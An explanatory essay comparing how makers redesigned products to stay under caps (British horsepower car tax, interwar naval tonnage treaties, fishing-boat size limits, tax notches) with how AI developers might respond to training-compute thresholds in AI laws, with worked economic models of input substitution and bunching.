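# How caps on a quantity are met by redesign: warship tonnage, engine taxes, emissions limits and AI training compute

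## What a cap limits and what it is meant to limit

Governments often restrain something that is hard to measure, such as the power of an engine or the fighting strength of a fleet, by limiting something easier to measure that usually goes with it. Britain's old car tax, for example, was based on a formula for horsepower. According to Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget*, owners paid £1 per horsepower from 1921, but the formula counted only the number of cylinders and their width. Two four-cylinder engines with cylinders three inches wide would both be rated at 14.4 horsepower and taxed the same, even if the pistons travelled three inches in one and four and a half in the other. The first engine would have a capacity of about 1,390 cubic centimetres and the second about 2,085. A designer who wanted more power without more tax could keep the cylinders narrow and make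 them longer.

Some laws now attach duties to artificial intelligence (AI) models according to their training compute, the total arithmetic used to produce a model. Developers might respond to these rules with redesign too. They could keep the compute figure low and the model's abilities high by doing more arithmetic for each answer and less in training, by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by dividing the training into pieces. To find out whether a rule causes such redesign, one has to separate it from false reporting and from technical progress that would have made the rule outdated anyway.

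### Ceilings and triggers

A cap is a rule that imposes a prohibition, a tax or a duty when a measured quantity exceeds a stated value. The cap is a ceiling if exceeding that value is unlawful, and a trigger if exceeding it is lawful but brings a tax or a duty.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 set ceilings on the size of warships. The official British print of the treaty, FCDO (1924), allows the British Empire two new capital ships, the largest class of warship, "not exceeding 35,000 tons" each. For warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers, Article XI, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, bars signatories from acquiring or building any above 10,000 tons, or letting anyone build one within their jurisdiction. A navy could not lawfully have an 11,000-ton cruiser, even by paying a fee or filling in a form.

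The compute thresholds in current AI laws trigger obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model above a stated amount of training compute poses "systemic risk". A company may lawfully cross this threshold, but it must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's access to the market and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such regimes, found that every regime it examined attached obligations to training compute and none attached any to the compute that a finished model uses.

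Whether a cap is a ceiling or a trigger affects how much a designer will sacrifice to stay under it. A navy bound by a treaty ceiling could accept a weaker ship, find a cleverer design, or lie about the weight. An AI developer facing a trigger can also exceed the threshold and carry out the duties that follow. It has no reason to sacrifice more to stay under the threshold than those duties would cost, and their cost may be small compared with the investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that acquiring the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Evidence from ceilings is therefore a guide to how far designs can change when there is no other lawful option, but it probably overstates the response to a mild trigger.

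The harm from a successful redesign also differs. A cruiser that keeps its full strength under 10,000 tons adds to the fleet that the treaty's makers wanted to restrain. If a developer keeps an AI model under a compute threshold without reducing its abilities, the model may be safe, but the developer has avoided the duty to check.

### Substitution, misreporting and obsolescence

Products end up under a line for different reasons. In honest compliance, the maker gives up some of what the rule is meant to limit, by fitting a smaller engine or building a weaker ship. In design substitution, the maker changes the design so that it truthfully meets the cap but keeps much of what the cap is meant to limit, as with the longer engine. In misreporting, the maker exceeds the cap and states a false value, which breaks the rule. In threshold obsolescence, a fixed line loses its meaning as technology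 improves, whether or not anyone tries to avoid it. Three questions distinguish these cases.

| Case | Was the reported value true? | Does the product defeat the rule's purpose? | Would the maker have chosen the design without the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest compliance | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Design substitution | Yes | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Misreporting | No | Usually | Usually |
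| Threshold obsolescence | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Yes |

Scales, drawings and logs can show whether a stated value was true, but whether a product defeats a rule's purpose depends on what that purpose was, and rules often have more than one. The long, narrow engine defeated the British tax if the tax was meant to charge powerful cars more. Some accounts hold that the tax was also meant to protect British makers from large, cheap American cars, and if so, it did that rather well. Hansard's *Motor car taxation horse power rating* records a complaint in Parliament in March 1921 that Ford cars were taxed heavily for the power they developed. The government declined to change the formula.

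The third question is the hardest, because nobody can observe the engine a firm would have built under a different law. The nearest substitutes are designs by makers who did not face the rule and designs that appeared after it ended, and the British tax offers both. In the same parliamentary answer, the government's spokesman, Mr Neal, said that English manufacturers had for many years built their engines with the formula in mind, whereas Ford, which built mainly for other markets, worked on different principles and so got a high rating. Britain dropped the formula for new cars in 1947. Some years later, *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, a paper for automotive engineers, said designers had been "almost forced" into narrow bores and long strokes, and noted a tendency since the change towards cylinders about as wide as the piston's travel.

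Those two comparisons are good evidence that the tax shaped British engines. They don't show how much of the growing gap between rated and real power was due to the tax, because engines were also running faster and burning fuel at higher pressures, so real power would have exceeded the rating whatever the shape of the cylinder. A single engine can be partly a case of substitution and partly one of obsolescence, and the same will be true of AI models.

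### How developers make and use an AI model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. Training happens in stages, and each later stage starts from a saved copy of the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a recent family of open models, describes the usual order, which begins with pretraining. In this stage the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web text, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

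The later stages are called post-training. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards outputs that a person or an automatic check rates highly. RL is now an important way to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems and to work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools.

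Using the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that the total over hundreds of millions of users can still exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. For a training cap, the compute used for one answer matters more than that total. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and on hard problems they tend to do better when they can write more of them. The extra steps use compute every time someone runs the model, but they add nothing to the compute of the training run, which is already over.

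Distillation is training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". It takes little compute because the student imitates good answers instead of having to discover them. It needs an existing teacher, so distillation alone does not extend the frontier of what models can do. Meta used a method of this general kind for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper, reports that the largest model helped to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Part of a small model's quality can thus come from a training run much larger than its own.

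### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For a standard ("dense") language model a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. The Commission's guidelines give providers this formula as one of two accepted methods. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved.

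Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

the same figure that Meta reports, and almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

The formula uses only the product of parameters and tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text can have the same total as a large model trained on less. It leaves out the quality of the text and the compute the model will use to produce answers. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula takes only the parameters active on each token, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) explains in its estimates for open models. A model with 405 billion parameters, only a tenth of them active on any one token, would come out at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it were trained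 on the same text as Llama.

That lower number would be accurate, since the computer would do a tenth of the arithmetic. But it would be poor evidence of design substitution, because cheaper training is reason enough to choose such a design even without a law. Meta's reason for rejecting it was also an engineering one, that a dense model was more stable to train.

### Why regulators chose training compute

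In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest early case for the measure. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts. This lets a regulator ask for precautions in advance. The total is also easy to calculate. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would take one chip about 200,000 weeks. Companies that rent out computing power can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

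Training compute is linked to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, the model's average error in prediction. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks, and greater ability can bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that every link is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and to base safeguards on tests of the model itself. The law journal article presents much the same view. The Commission uses compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose, and calls it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present.

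Heim and Koessler list among the advantages of training compute that it is "relatively robust to circumvention attempts". They reason that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a less capable model, so a developer cannot simply cut compute and keep the same capability. A score on a particular benchmark would be easier to manipulate. They expect better algorithms to let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they class this as natural progress rather than circumvention. Their distinction matches the one between threshold obsolescence and design substitution.

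The claim's weak point is the phrase "for a given architecture and training algorithm", because design substitution means changing the architecture or the method. With those held fixed, the claim is close to true by construction. The questions to test are how much a developer can gain by changing them, and whether a compute rule gives developers a reason to do so that they didn't already have from wanting to cut costs. Heim and Koessler's figures suggest that there was some room for such gains even in 2024. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually used around 1% of the pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They still advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because developers fine-tune the same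 model repeatedly and would have to recount each time. They also advised regulators to allow for the later gains when setting the threshold.

That advice has held up less well than the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats inference, distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways in which a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Progress in algorithms also weakens the threshold. The law journal article cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for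 three years, a developer could match a given model with a sixteenth of its training compute, without any intention of avoiding regulation. This is strong evidence that a fixed threshold will become less effective over time, but much weaker evidence that developers will redesign their models to get under one.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that second point. Economic theory gives the conditions under which replacing a capped input is cheap. The design records of warships, car engines and export-limited chips sometimes include the makers' reasons, so they are the best evidence on the third question in the table, although the best-remembered cases tend to be the striking ones. Statistical studies of cars cover whole markets and can detect models clustered just on the favourable side of a threshold, but they seldom reveal why a particular model is there. Legal texts define what is counted,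 and therefore which redesigns would be worthwhile. Machine-learning experiments measure how far inference compute can replace training compute, which is evidence of what developers could do, not of what a law makes them do. The most direct evidence is the compute of the models that companies have released, but it is patchy because many developers of the most advanced models publish little about how they train them.

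## The economics of capping one input

Producers combine several inputs to get the output a regulator cares about. A boat's catch, for example, depends on its size, its engine, its nets and its crew. When a rule caps one input, the effect on output depends on how much producers can compensate by using more of the others. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for the maximum output from given amounts of the inputs.

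### How easily one input replaces another

A standard choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With a capped input T and an uncapped input I, output Q is

Q = [s × T^ρ + (1 − s) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where s is the weight of T, between 0 and 1, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily the inputs replace each other. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising maker raises the ratio of I to T when T becomes 1% more expensive relative to I. If σ is 2, the maker responds with about 2% more I for each unit of T. If σ is 0, the maker keeps the same ratio at any price.

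Suppose T and I have equal weight, each costs $1 a unit, and a maker uses 100 of each to produce an output of 100. A regulator then caps T. The table gives the amount of I needed to keep output at 100.

| σ | Output Q | I needed if the cap on T is 50 | I needed if the cap on T is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the smaller of T and I | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 2TI / (T + I) | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
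| 1 | √(T × I) | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | ((√T + √I) / 2)² | 167 | 284 |
| unlimited | (T + I) / 2 | 150 | 190 |

When σ is 0, the product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a cap on T is also a cap on output. When σ is 0.5, the maker can make up for a mild cap by using more of I. With T at 80, 133 units of I keep output at its original level. But output always stays below twice T, no matter how much of I the maker adds, so a cap of 10 holds output below 20. Whenever σ is less than 1, output has a limit proportional to T. When σ is more than 1, the maker could in principle do without T. At σ = 2, 400 units of I alone would produce the original output.

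The cost of redesign also depends on how tight the cap is. When σ is 1, a cap of 95 raises the maker's total cost from $200 to only $200.26, because mixes close to the cheapest one cost almost the same. A cap of 50 raises it to $250, and a cap of 10 to $1,010. Redesign is therefore most tempting for products that would otherwise slightly exceed the cap.

### A tenfold cut, worked through

Economists call the case of σ = 1 the Cobb–Douglas function. When the two inputs differ in importance, it takes the form

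Q = T^a × I^b

so that 1% more T adds about a% to output and 1% more I adds about b%. If a rule cuts T to a tenth, T^a shrinks by a factor of 10^a. To hold output, I must grow by a factor of 10^(a/b). If T is half as important as I (a/b = 0.5), that factor is about 3.2. If T is twice as important (a/b = 2), it is 100.

The cost depends on how much the maker was spending on each input. With this function, the cheapest plan divides spending between T and I in the ratio of a to b. A maker with a budget of $300 and a/b = 0.5 spends $100 on T and $200 on I. After the cut, it spends $10 on T and $632 on I, a little over twice as much in total. With a/b = 2, the maker starts with $200 on T and $100 on I and ends with $20 and $10,000, about 33 times the old budget. These figures hold only if a and b stay constant over the whole range, which is optimistic when an input has to grow a hundredfold.

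The comparison changes if the maker pays for T once, when designing the product, and for I each time someone uses it. Suppose T costs $1 million and I costs $1 per use. A tenfold cut in T saves $900,000. Keeping output the same then adds $2.16 to the cost of each use if a/b is 0.5, and $99 if it is 2. The redesigned product costs more in total only after about 416,000 uses in the first case and 9,100 in the second. A maker who expected fewer uses would prefer the design with less T even without a cap, so choosing it is not in itself evidence of avoidance. Training compute and inference compute have this cost structure, and machine-learning experiments have measured how far one can replace the other.

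### Notches and bunching

A regulator seldom knows σ, but can see where products end up. A tax or duty that begins at a line creates a notch, a point where the burden jumps. Pakistan's income tax had many notches, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income. Suppose such a tax takes 10% of incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 12% of the whole of any larger income. A person who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000. One who earns 101,000 keeps 88,880, and would need to earn about 102,270 to keep 90,000. Nobody who understands the tax and can adjust freely would choose an income between 100,000 and 102,270. In most countries the higher rate applies only to the income above the line. Economists call that a kink, and the incentive to stop at it is much weaker because earning more never leaves the taxpayer with less.

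Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan between 2006 and 2008. In their model, people who would have earned somewhat more than the line move down to it, leaving a bunch of taxpayers at the line and a hole above it. The last person to move is indifferent between stopping at the line and earning the best available income above it. From how far this person moves, they infer the elasticity, meaning how strongly income responds to the share of extra earnings that people keep. In the invented example above, where the tax rate rises by two points at 100,000 rupees, their formula implies that even with an elasticity of only 0.2, everyone who would have earned between 100,000 and about 111,200 rupees moves down to 100,000. The largest of these moves cuts a person's income by about a tenth.

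The Pakistani data broadly fit this picture. Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch, and wage earners bunched less. Yet about 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in income ranges where earning less would have left them better off did not react. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people misunderstanding the tax or not noticing it. They estimate that without such frictions the bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. The underlying elasticities were still modest, at about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. In the published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), they conclude that notches are inefficient because they cause large responses even when elasticities are small. A cluster of products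 just under a line is therefore good evidence that makers can move a short distance cheaply, but poor evidence that they could replace most of the capped input.

Measuring a bunch requires an estimate of how many people or products would have been there without the line. The usual method, described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, is to fit a smooth curve to the distribution on both sides, leaving out the region around the line, and extend the curve across that region. The surplus below the line is an estimate of how many moved, and the shortfall above it shows where they came from. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this depends on the assumed curve. If the hidden differences between people could follow any pattern, the elasticity could not be inferred from the size of the bunch. Other econometricians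 accept this for kinks but dispute it for notches. A regulator of ships or AI models has a more practical problem, because there may be only a few dozen products to count and designers like round numbers even without a law.

A change in the rule gives firmer evidence that the rule caused the bunching. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule without notches, and the bunching at the old notches disappeared. But bunching caused by a rule may still include false reports as well as real changes. Kleven and Waseem compared the incomes that wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. With products, a regulator can also look at the features that the rule does not cap. If boats just under a length limit are unusually wide and powerful for their length, their owners have probably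 redesigned them, whereas owners of ordinary boats a foot shorter have simply complied. Studies of cars near tax and fuel-economy thresholds both count the cars and compare their features.

### What happens to the things a rule does not measure

Some rules set the limit on one feature according to another, such as by letting heavier cars emit more. Economists call this attribute-based regulation. It spreads the burden more evenly between makers of small and large products, but it also lets makers comply by changing the second feature. Suppose a rule allows one more gram of emissions per kilometre for every 20 kilograms of weight, and cutting emissions by a gram costs the maker $50 a car. Each added kilogram then saves the maker $2.50 in emissions cuts. The maker gains by adding weight as long as each extra kilogram costs less than $2.50, including the cost of offsetting the emissions it causes,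 even if no buyer wants a heavier car.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem in pay. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only the first. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Its critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the worker is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

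bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. If B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6 when each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other, and 2 when it takes a full hour. In an extreme case, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's care, and a job done without care is worthless. If the builder's costs depend only on total effort, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from care, so the best contract is a fixed fee.

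With a cap, the unmeasured things are harmful instead of valuable. The regulator penalises one input, and makers turn to others that serve the same end. The same reasoning still applies, so the more easily makers can shift, the less a regulator should rely on the measured quantity alone. That favours a mild duty over a harsh prohibition when the measure is crude, and it supports Heim and Koessler's advice to use training compute only as a first filter. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who cannot reward a task well can restrict the activities that compete with it. A regulator can similarly cap the substitutes too.

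Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a warning about the evidence used to choose a measure. Without a cap, makers tend to increase T and I together, so T predicts output well. A cap on T gives them a reason to increase I alone, and T may then predict output poorly. In the σ = 1 row of the table, a maker with 10 units of T would normally use 10 of I and produce 10, but a maker under a cap might combine the same 10 units of T with 1,000 of I and produce 100.

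### Fishing boats under tonnage and length limits

Fisheries are a good test of this theory, because governments have often capped boats instead of catches. When anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until the cost of fishing has used up the surplus the fish could have earned (the resource rent). According to Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, Canada tried to prevent this in British Columbia's salmon fishery by limiting the number of boats from the 1969 season, with some 5,800 licences, and then the tonnage of each boat in 1971. For the rest of the decade, fishermen looked for ways around the rules as the government added more. The usual way is to put more of the unrestricted inputs into a boat of restricted size, which economists call "capital stuffing".

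Length limits have had similar results. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reports that owners have got around them by making boats wider or fitting stronger engines. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Vessel replacement rules for vessels less than 19.8M (65') LOA* bar some scallop fishermen with boats under 45 feet from moving to a boat of 45 feet or more. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told parliament's fisheries committee about very wide, deep boats that were 44 feet 11 inches long. He thought they were expensive to run, uncomfortable and not necessarily right for the fishery, but the best choice for their owners under the rules.

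Alaska had a comparable problem with wide, high-capacity boats of 58 feet, just inside its class for boats under 60 feet. The regional fisheries council considered limiting width to one foot for every three feet of length. NMFS's *Vessel Capacity Limits in the Gulf of Alaska* (2009), a paper by the federal fisheries service, advised against this attribute-based rule because owners could comply by changing the licensed length instead of the width. A 58-foot boat would normally be allowed a width of about 19 feet. But the limit was tied to the fishing licence, so an owner could build the boat 22 feet wide and buy a licence from a 70-foot boat, which would permit 23.3 feet. Owners could also add better gear or engines. Some had already removed bulwarks or fitted detachable bowsprits to meet the official definition of length.

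*Modified and made-to-fit*, a Baird Maritime trade column, describes one case of redesign and one of cheating. In the first, a builder had to meet a 58-foot limit, and inspectors measured length to the top of the rudder stock, the shaft that turns the rudder. He tilted the shaft forward and gained nearly a foot of boat with little effect on the steering. In the second, a Canadian with a 54-foot boat and a 53-foot licence is said to have jacked up the bow before the inspector came. When the boat still measured 53 feet 8 inches, he reportedly sent the inspector to lunch and jacked it higher.

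Such stories show that substitution happens, but not how much of the capped input it replaces. Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, tried to measure this with survey data on 245 British Columbia salmon boats from the 1982 season. She argues that ordinary elasticities of substitution are the wrong tool because they assume that firms choose every input freely. In an earlier study of unregulated New England trawlers, for example, a 1% rise in the price of capital went with 2.1% more use of fuel and 2.8% less use of capital. The owners therefore used only about 0.75% more fuel for each 1% cut in capital.

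Dupont instead estimated an "elasticity of intensity", the percentage change in an uncapped input when permitted tonnage rises by 1%. It is negative when the input replaces tonnage and positive when owners use the two together, so that a smaller boat also gets less of the other input. Her detailed results cover seine boats, which are the largest type and catch salmon in nets, and gillnet-troll boats, which use both nets and lines.

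| Uncapped input | Seine boats (21) | Gillnet-troll boats (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Gear | −0.425 | +1.608 |
| Labour | −0.010 | +0.452 |
| Fuel | +0.336 | +0.571 |

If a seine boat's tonnage were cut by 10%, its owner would use about 4% more gear, roughly the same labour and 3% less fuel. The owner of a gillnet-troll boat would use less of all three, although the estimate for gear is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Troll boats resembled seine boats, and gillnet boats resembled gillnet-troll boats. Dupont concludes that the cap worked for two of the four types, but those two caught only 38% of the fish. Her journal article, *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (1991), also reports substitution for two types.

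Substitution thus occurred but was far from complete. In her 1989 paper, Dupont describes the possibilities for substitution as "not large" and ranks the rent lost through it below the losses from having too many boats and from having the wrong mix of types. She estimates that the boats in her sample earned a surplus of about $1.1 million and could have earned $4.4 million if each had been at its best tonnage.

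Those figures deserve some caution. The gear estimate for seine boats comes from 21 boats and is only 1.7 times its standard error. Her model also assumes that the tonnage cap kept every boat smaller than its owner wanted, but she estimates that the best size for a seine boat averaged 21.5 tons, below the actual average of 23.9. She could not statistically distinguish the best tonnage from the actual tonnage for any of the four boat types. If the cap hardly constrained the average seine boat, the gear on those boats is weak evidence of what owners would do under a much tighter cap.

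### When a cap still works

A cap on one input can hold down output permanently if other inputs are poor substitutes for the capped one. This seems to have been true of gillnet-troll boats, whose owners had no substitute for tonnage. In *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery*, Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart (2011) likewise find in theory that when a rule limits fishing firms' capital, the rent they earn depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and the inputs they can still vary.

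A cap can still work where good substitutes exist if they are expensive. If crossing the limit only triggers a duty, the substitutes need only cost more than complying with that duty. Alaska's 60-foot line was partly a trigger of this kind, because shorter boats did not have to carry federal observers. NMFS recognised that owners might build short, wide boats to avoid that expense. An owner who wanted a much larger boat would have had less reason to do so.

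Regulators can raise the cost of substitution by capping more inputs, but each new cap needs its own definition and inspections. An inspector can check a boat's length at the dock, but for width, NMFS would have required certified surveyors to measure boats in drydock, at perhaps $2,700 for a single boat in a remote port. Regulators can instead limit the output itself, if inspectors can weigh it. FAO credits tradable shares of the total catch with substantial long-term declines in fishing capacity, for example in Alaska's halibut and sablefish fishery, though fishermen may respond by throwing less valuable fish back.

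Finally, substitution takes time. FAO finds that restrictions on entry, boats and gear reduce capacity only in the short term, and that licence limits slow its growth without stopping it. This is not enough for a fish stock that needs lasting protection, but a few years' delay may be all a government wants from a cap if it needs time to negotiate a treaty or test a new technology. The length of the delay depends on how fast makers can add the other input. In the σ = 1 example, a maker who could increase I by 20% a year would need about four years to make up for a halving of T, and nearly thirteen to make up for a tenfold cut.

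## Warships and missiles built to treaty limits

Arms treaties between the world wars set limits on warships, and naval historians have documented in detail how designers worked within them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to the first treaty at a conference in Washington in February 1922, to end a race in battleships. Some navies used both clever design and cheating on the same ship.

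### What counted as a ton

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited capital ships to 35,000 tons and a gun bore of 16 inches, and cruisers and other smaller warships to 10,000 tons and a bore of 8 inches. Aircraft carriers could normally displace up to 27,000 tons. The treaty also capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships and of carriers. Japan's caps were 315,000 and 81,000 tons, three-fifths of the American and British ones. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines had no such cap. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history website, Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, and the argument grew so heated that the negotiators dropped the idea of a cruiser total.

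A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so rises as it takes on supplies. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as that of the ship complete and ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition, provisions and equipment for war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is what boilers turn into steam. Naval Gazing traces the exclusion to the American delegates, who pointed out that a ship built for the Pacific needed far more fuel than one built for the Mediterranean, and would have to give up guns or armour to carry it if fuel counted. Other accounts credit the British, who had the same interest.

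Standard displacement excluded fuel, so a ship could carry more oil for longer range without counting as a heavier ship. A battleship with 3,800 tons of oil had the same standard displacement as an identical one with 1,000 tons. The negotiators intended this, so a navy that built long-range ships was not defeating the rule.

Other parts of the definition were vague. In Hansard (1931), a member of Parliament asked whether all the signatories counted stores in the same way. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, replied that it counted a weight of 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, and the usual number of rounds for each gun, but did not know what other navies counted. A navy could gain little from the vagueness about men. For a battleship with a crew of 1,314, the British allowance comes to about 188 tons, so halving it would have saved less than 100 tons out of 35,000.

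### The water in the Nelson class

Before the conference, Britain had ordered four G3 battlecruisers of 48,000 tons each, with nine 16-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots. It cancelled them and built two battleships to the treaty limit instead, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes how the designers kept the nine guns and saved weight elsewhere. The G3 already had all its gun turrets ahead of the engines. The new design packed them closer together, so that a shorter stretch of thick armour could protect the ammunition. The designers also used stronger steel, aluminium fittings and deck planks of fir instead of teak. Even with these savings, the navy had to accept a much slower ship, with a designed speed of 23 knots. Most of this was honest compliance with the treaty.

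The torpedo protection is harder to classify. The ships had a layer of empty compartments along each side, with a layer of water-filled ones behind it, to absorb an explosion. Filling the inner layer took 2,870 tons of water, which made the ship sit 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot. According to Naval Gazing, the British held that this water was not part of the standard load and so did not count toward the limit. They tried to hide the practice, but most other navies noticed it.

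The two ships had standard displacements of about 33,300 to 33,700 tons. With the protective water included, they would have displaced about 36,200 to 36,600 tons, or 3% to 5% above the limit. Whether the design was lawful or Britain misstated the weight depends on how one reads the definition of standard displacement. The definition excluded only fuel and feed water, and it included equipment for war, which the protective water arguably was. When the powers defined standard displacement for submarines in 1930, they expressly excluded "ballast water of any kind", but they added no such words for surface ships. The secrecy suggests that the Admiralty had doubts, although Naval Gazing cites no Admiralty document on the motive.

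The United States stretched a clause more openly. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, came to 36,000 tons each. Another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for defence against aircraft and submarines, and the Americans argued that it also covered the conversions. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, for most of their careers.

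### The rush to 10,000 tons

The cruiser limit was based on an existing British type, the Hawkins class, and every major navy was soon building cruisers up to that limit. A critical 1931 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute argued that the treaty had created a new kind of ship. European navies had been building fast cruisers with 6-inch guns, and the war had not shown them a need for 8-inch guns. According to the article, the new type was no better than smaller cruisers at scouting and worse at stopping torpedo attacks. American officers felt they had to have these ships anyway, because rival navies had them and the treaty allowed no stronger cruisers.

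Ships clustered just under the limit, but many were larger than they would have been without it. A navy that might have been content with 7,000 tons built 10,000 because it expected its rivals to. Navies also shifted money between types of ship. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), Michael Krepon argues that the treaty only redirected the competition from battleships to heavy cruisers and submarines. The Hawkins class is counterevidence, since it shows that at least one navy wanted large cruisers before any treaty encouraged them.

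These cruisers differed in weight more than their declared tonnages suggest. The American *Pensacola*, with ten 8-inch guns, weighed about 9,100 tons, so its designers left 900 tons of the 10,000-ton limit unused that could have gone into armour. Japan's four Myōkō-class cruisers, also with ten guns of about 8 inches, weighed about 11,600 tons, 16% over the limit. Some of their strength came from breaking the limit, so they are poor evidence of how much clever design could achieve within it.

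### A carrier too small to count

The Japanese aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* is a clearer example of redesign to meet a cap. The Washington treaty defined a carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" built to carry aircraft. A smaller one therefore did not count against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance, about two-thirds of which had already gone to two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryūjō*, planned at about 7,900 tons. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull with almost no armour and a single hangar.

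Five months later the same powers met in London and signed a second treaty. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as a ship built to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement". *Ryūjō* now had to fit within Japan's total, so its small size was no longer an advantage. Before the launch in 1931, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard to 48, and the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. The narrow hull became top-heavy, and the crew could operate only 37 of the aircraft at one time. Japan completed no other carrier of this type.

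### Light cruisers that became heavy cruisers

The London treaty of 1930 also set separate totals for the three largest navies' heavy cruisers, which had guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, which had guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan could have twelve heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light cruisers. Each light cruiser could weigh as much as 10,000 tons.

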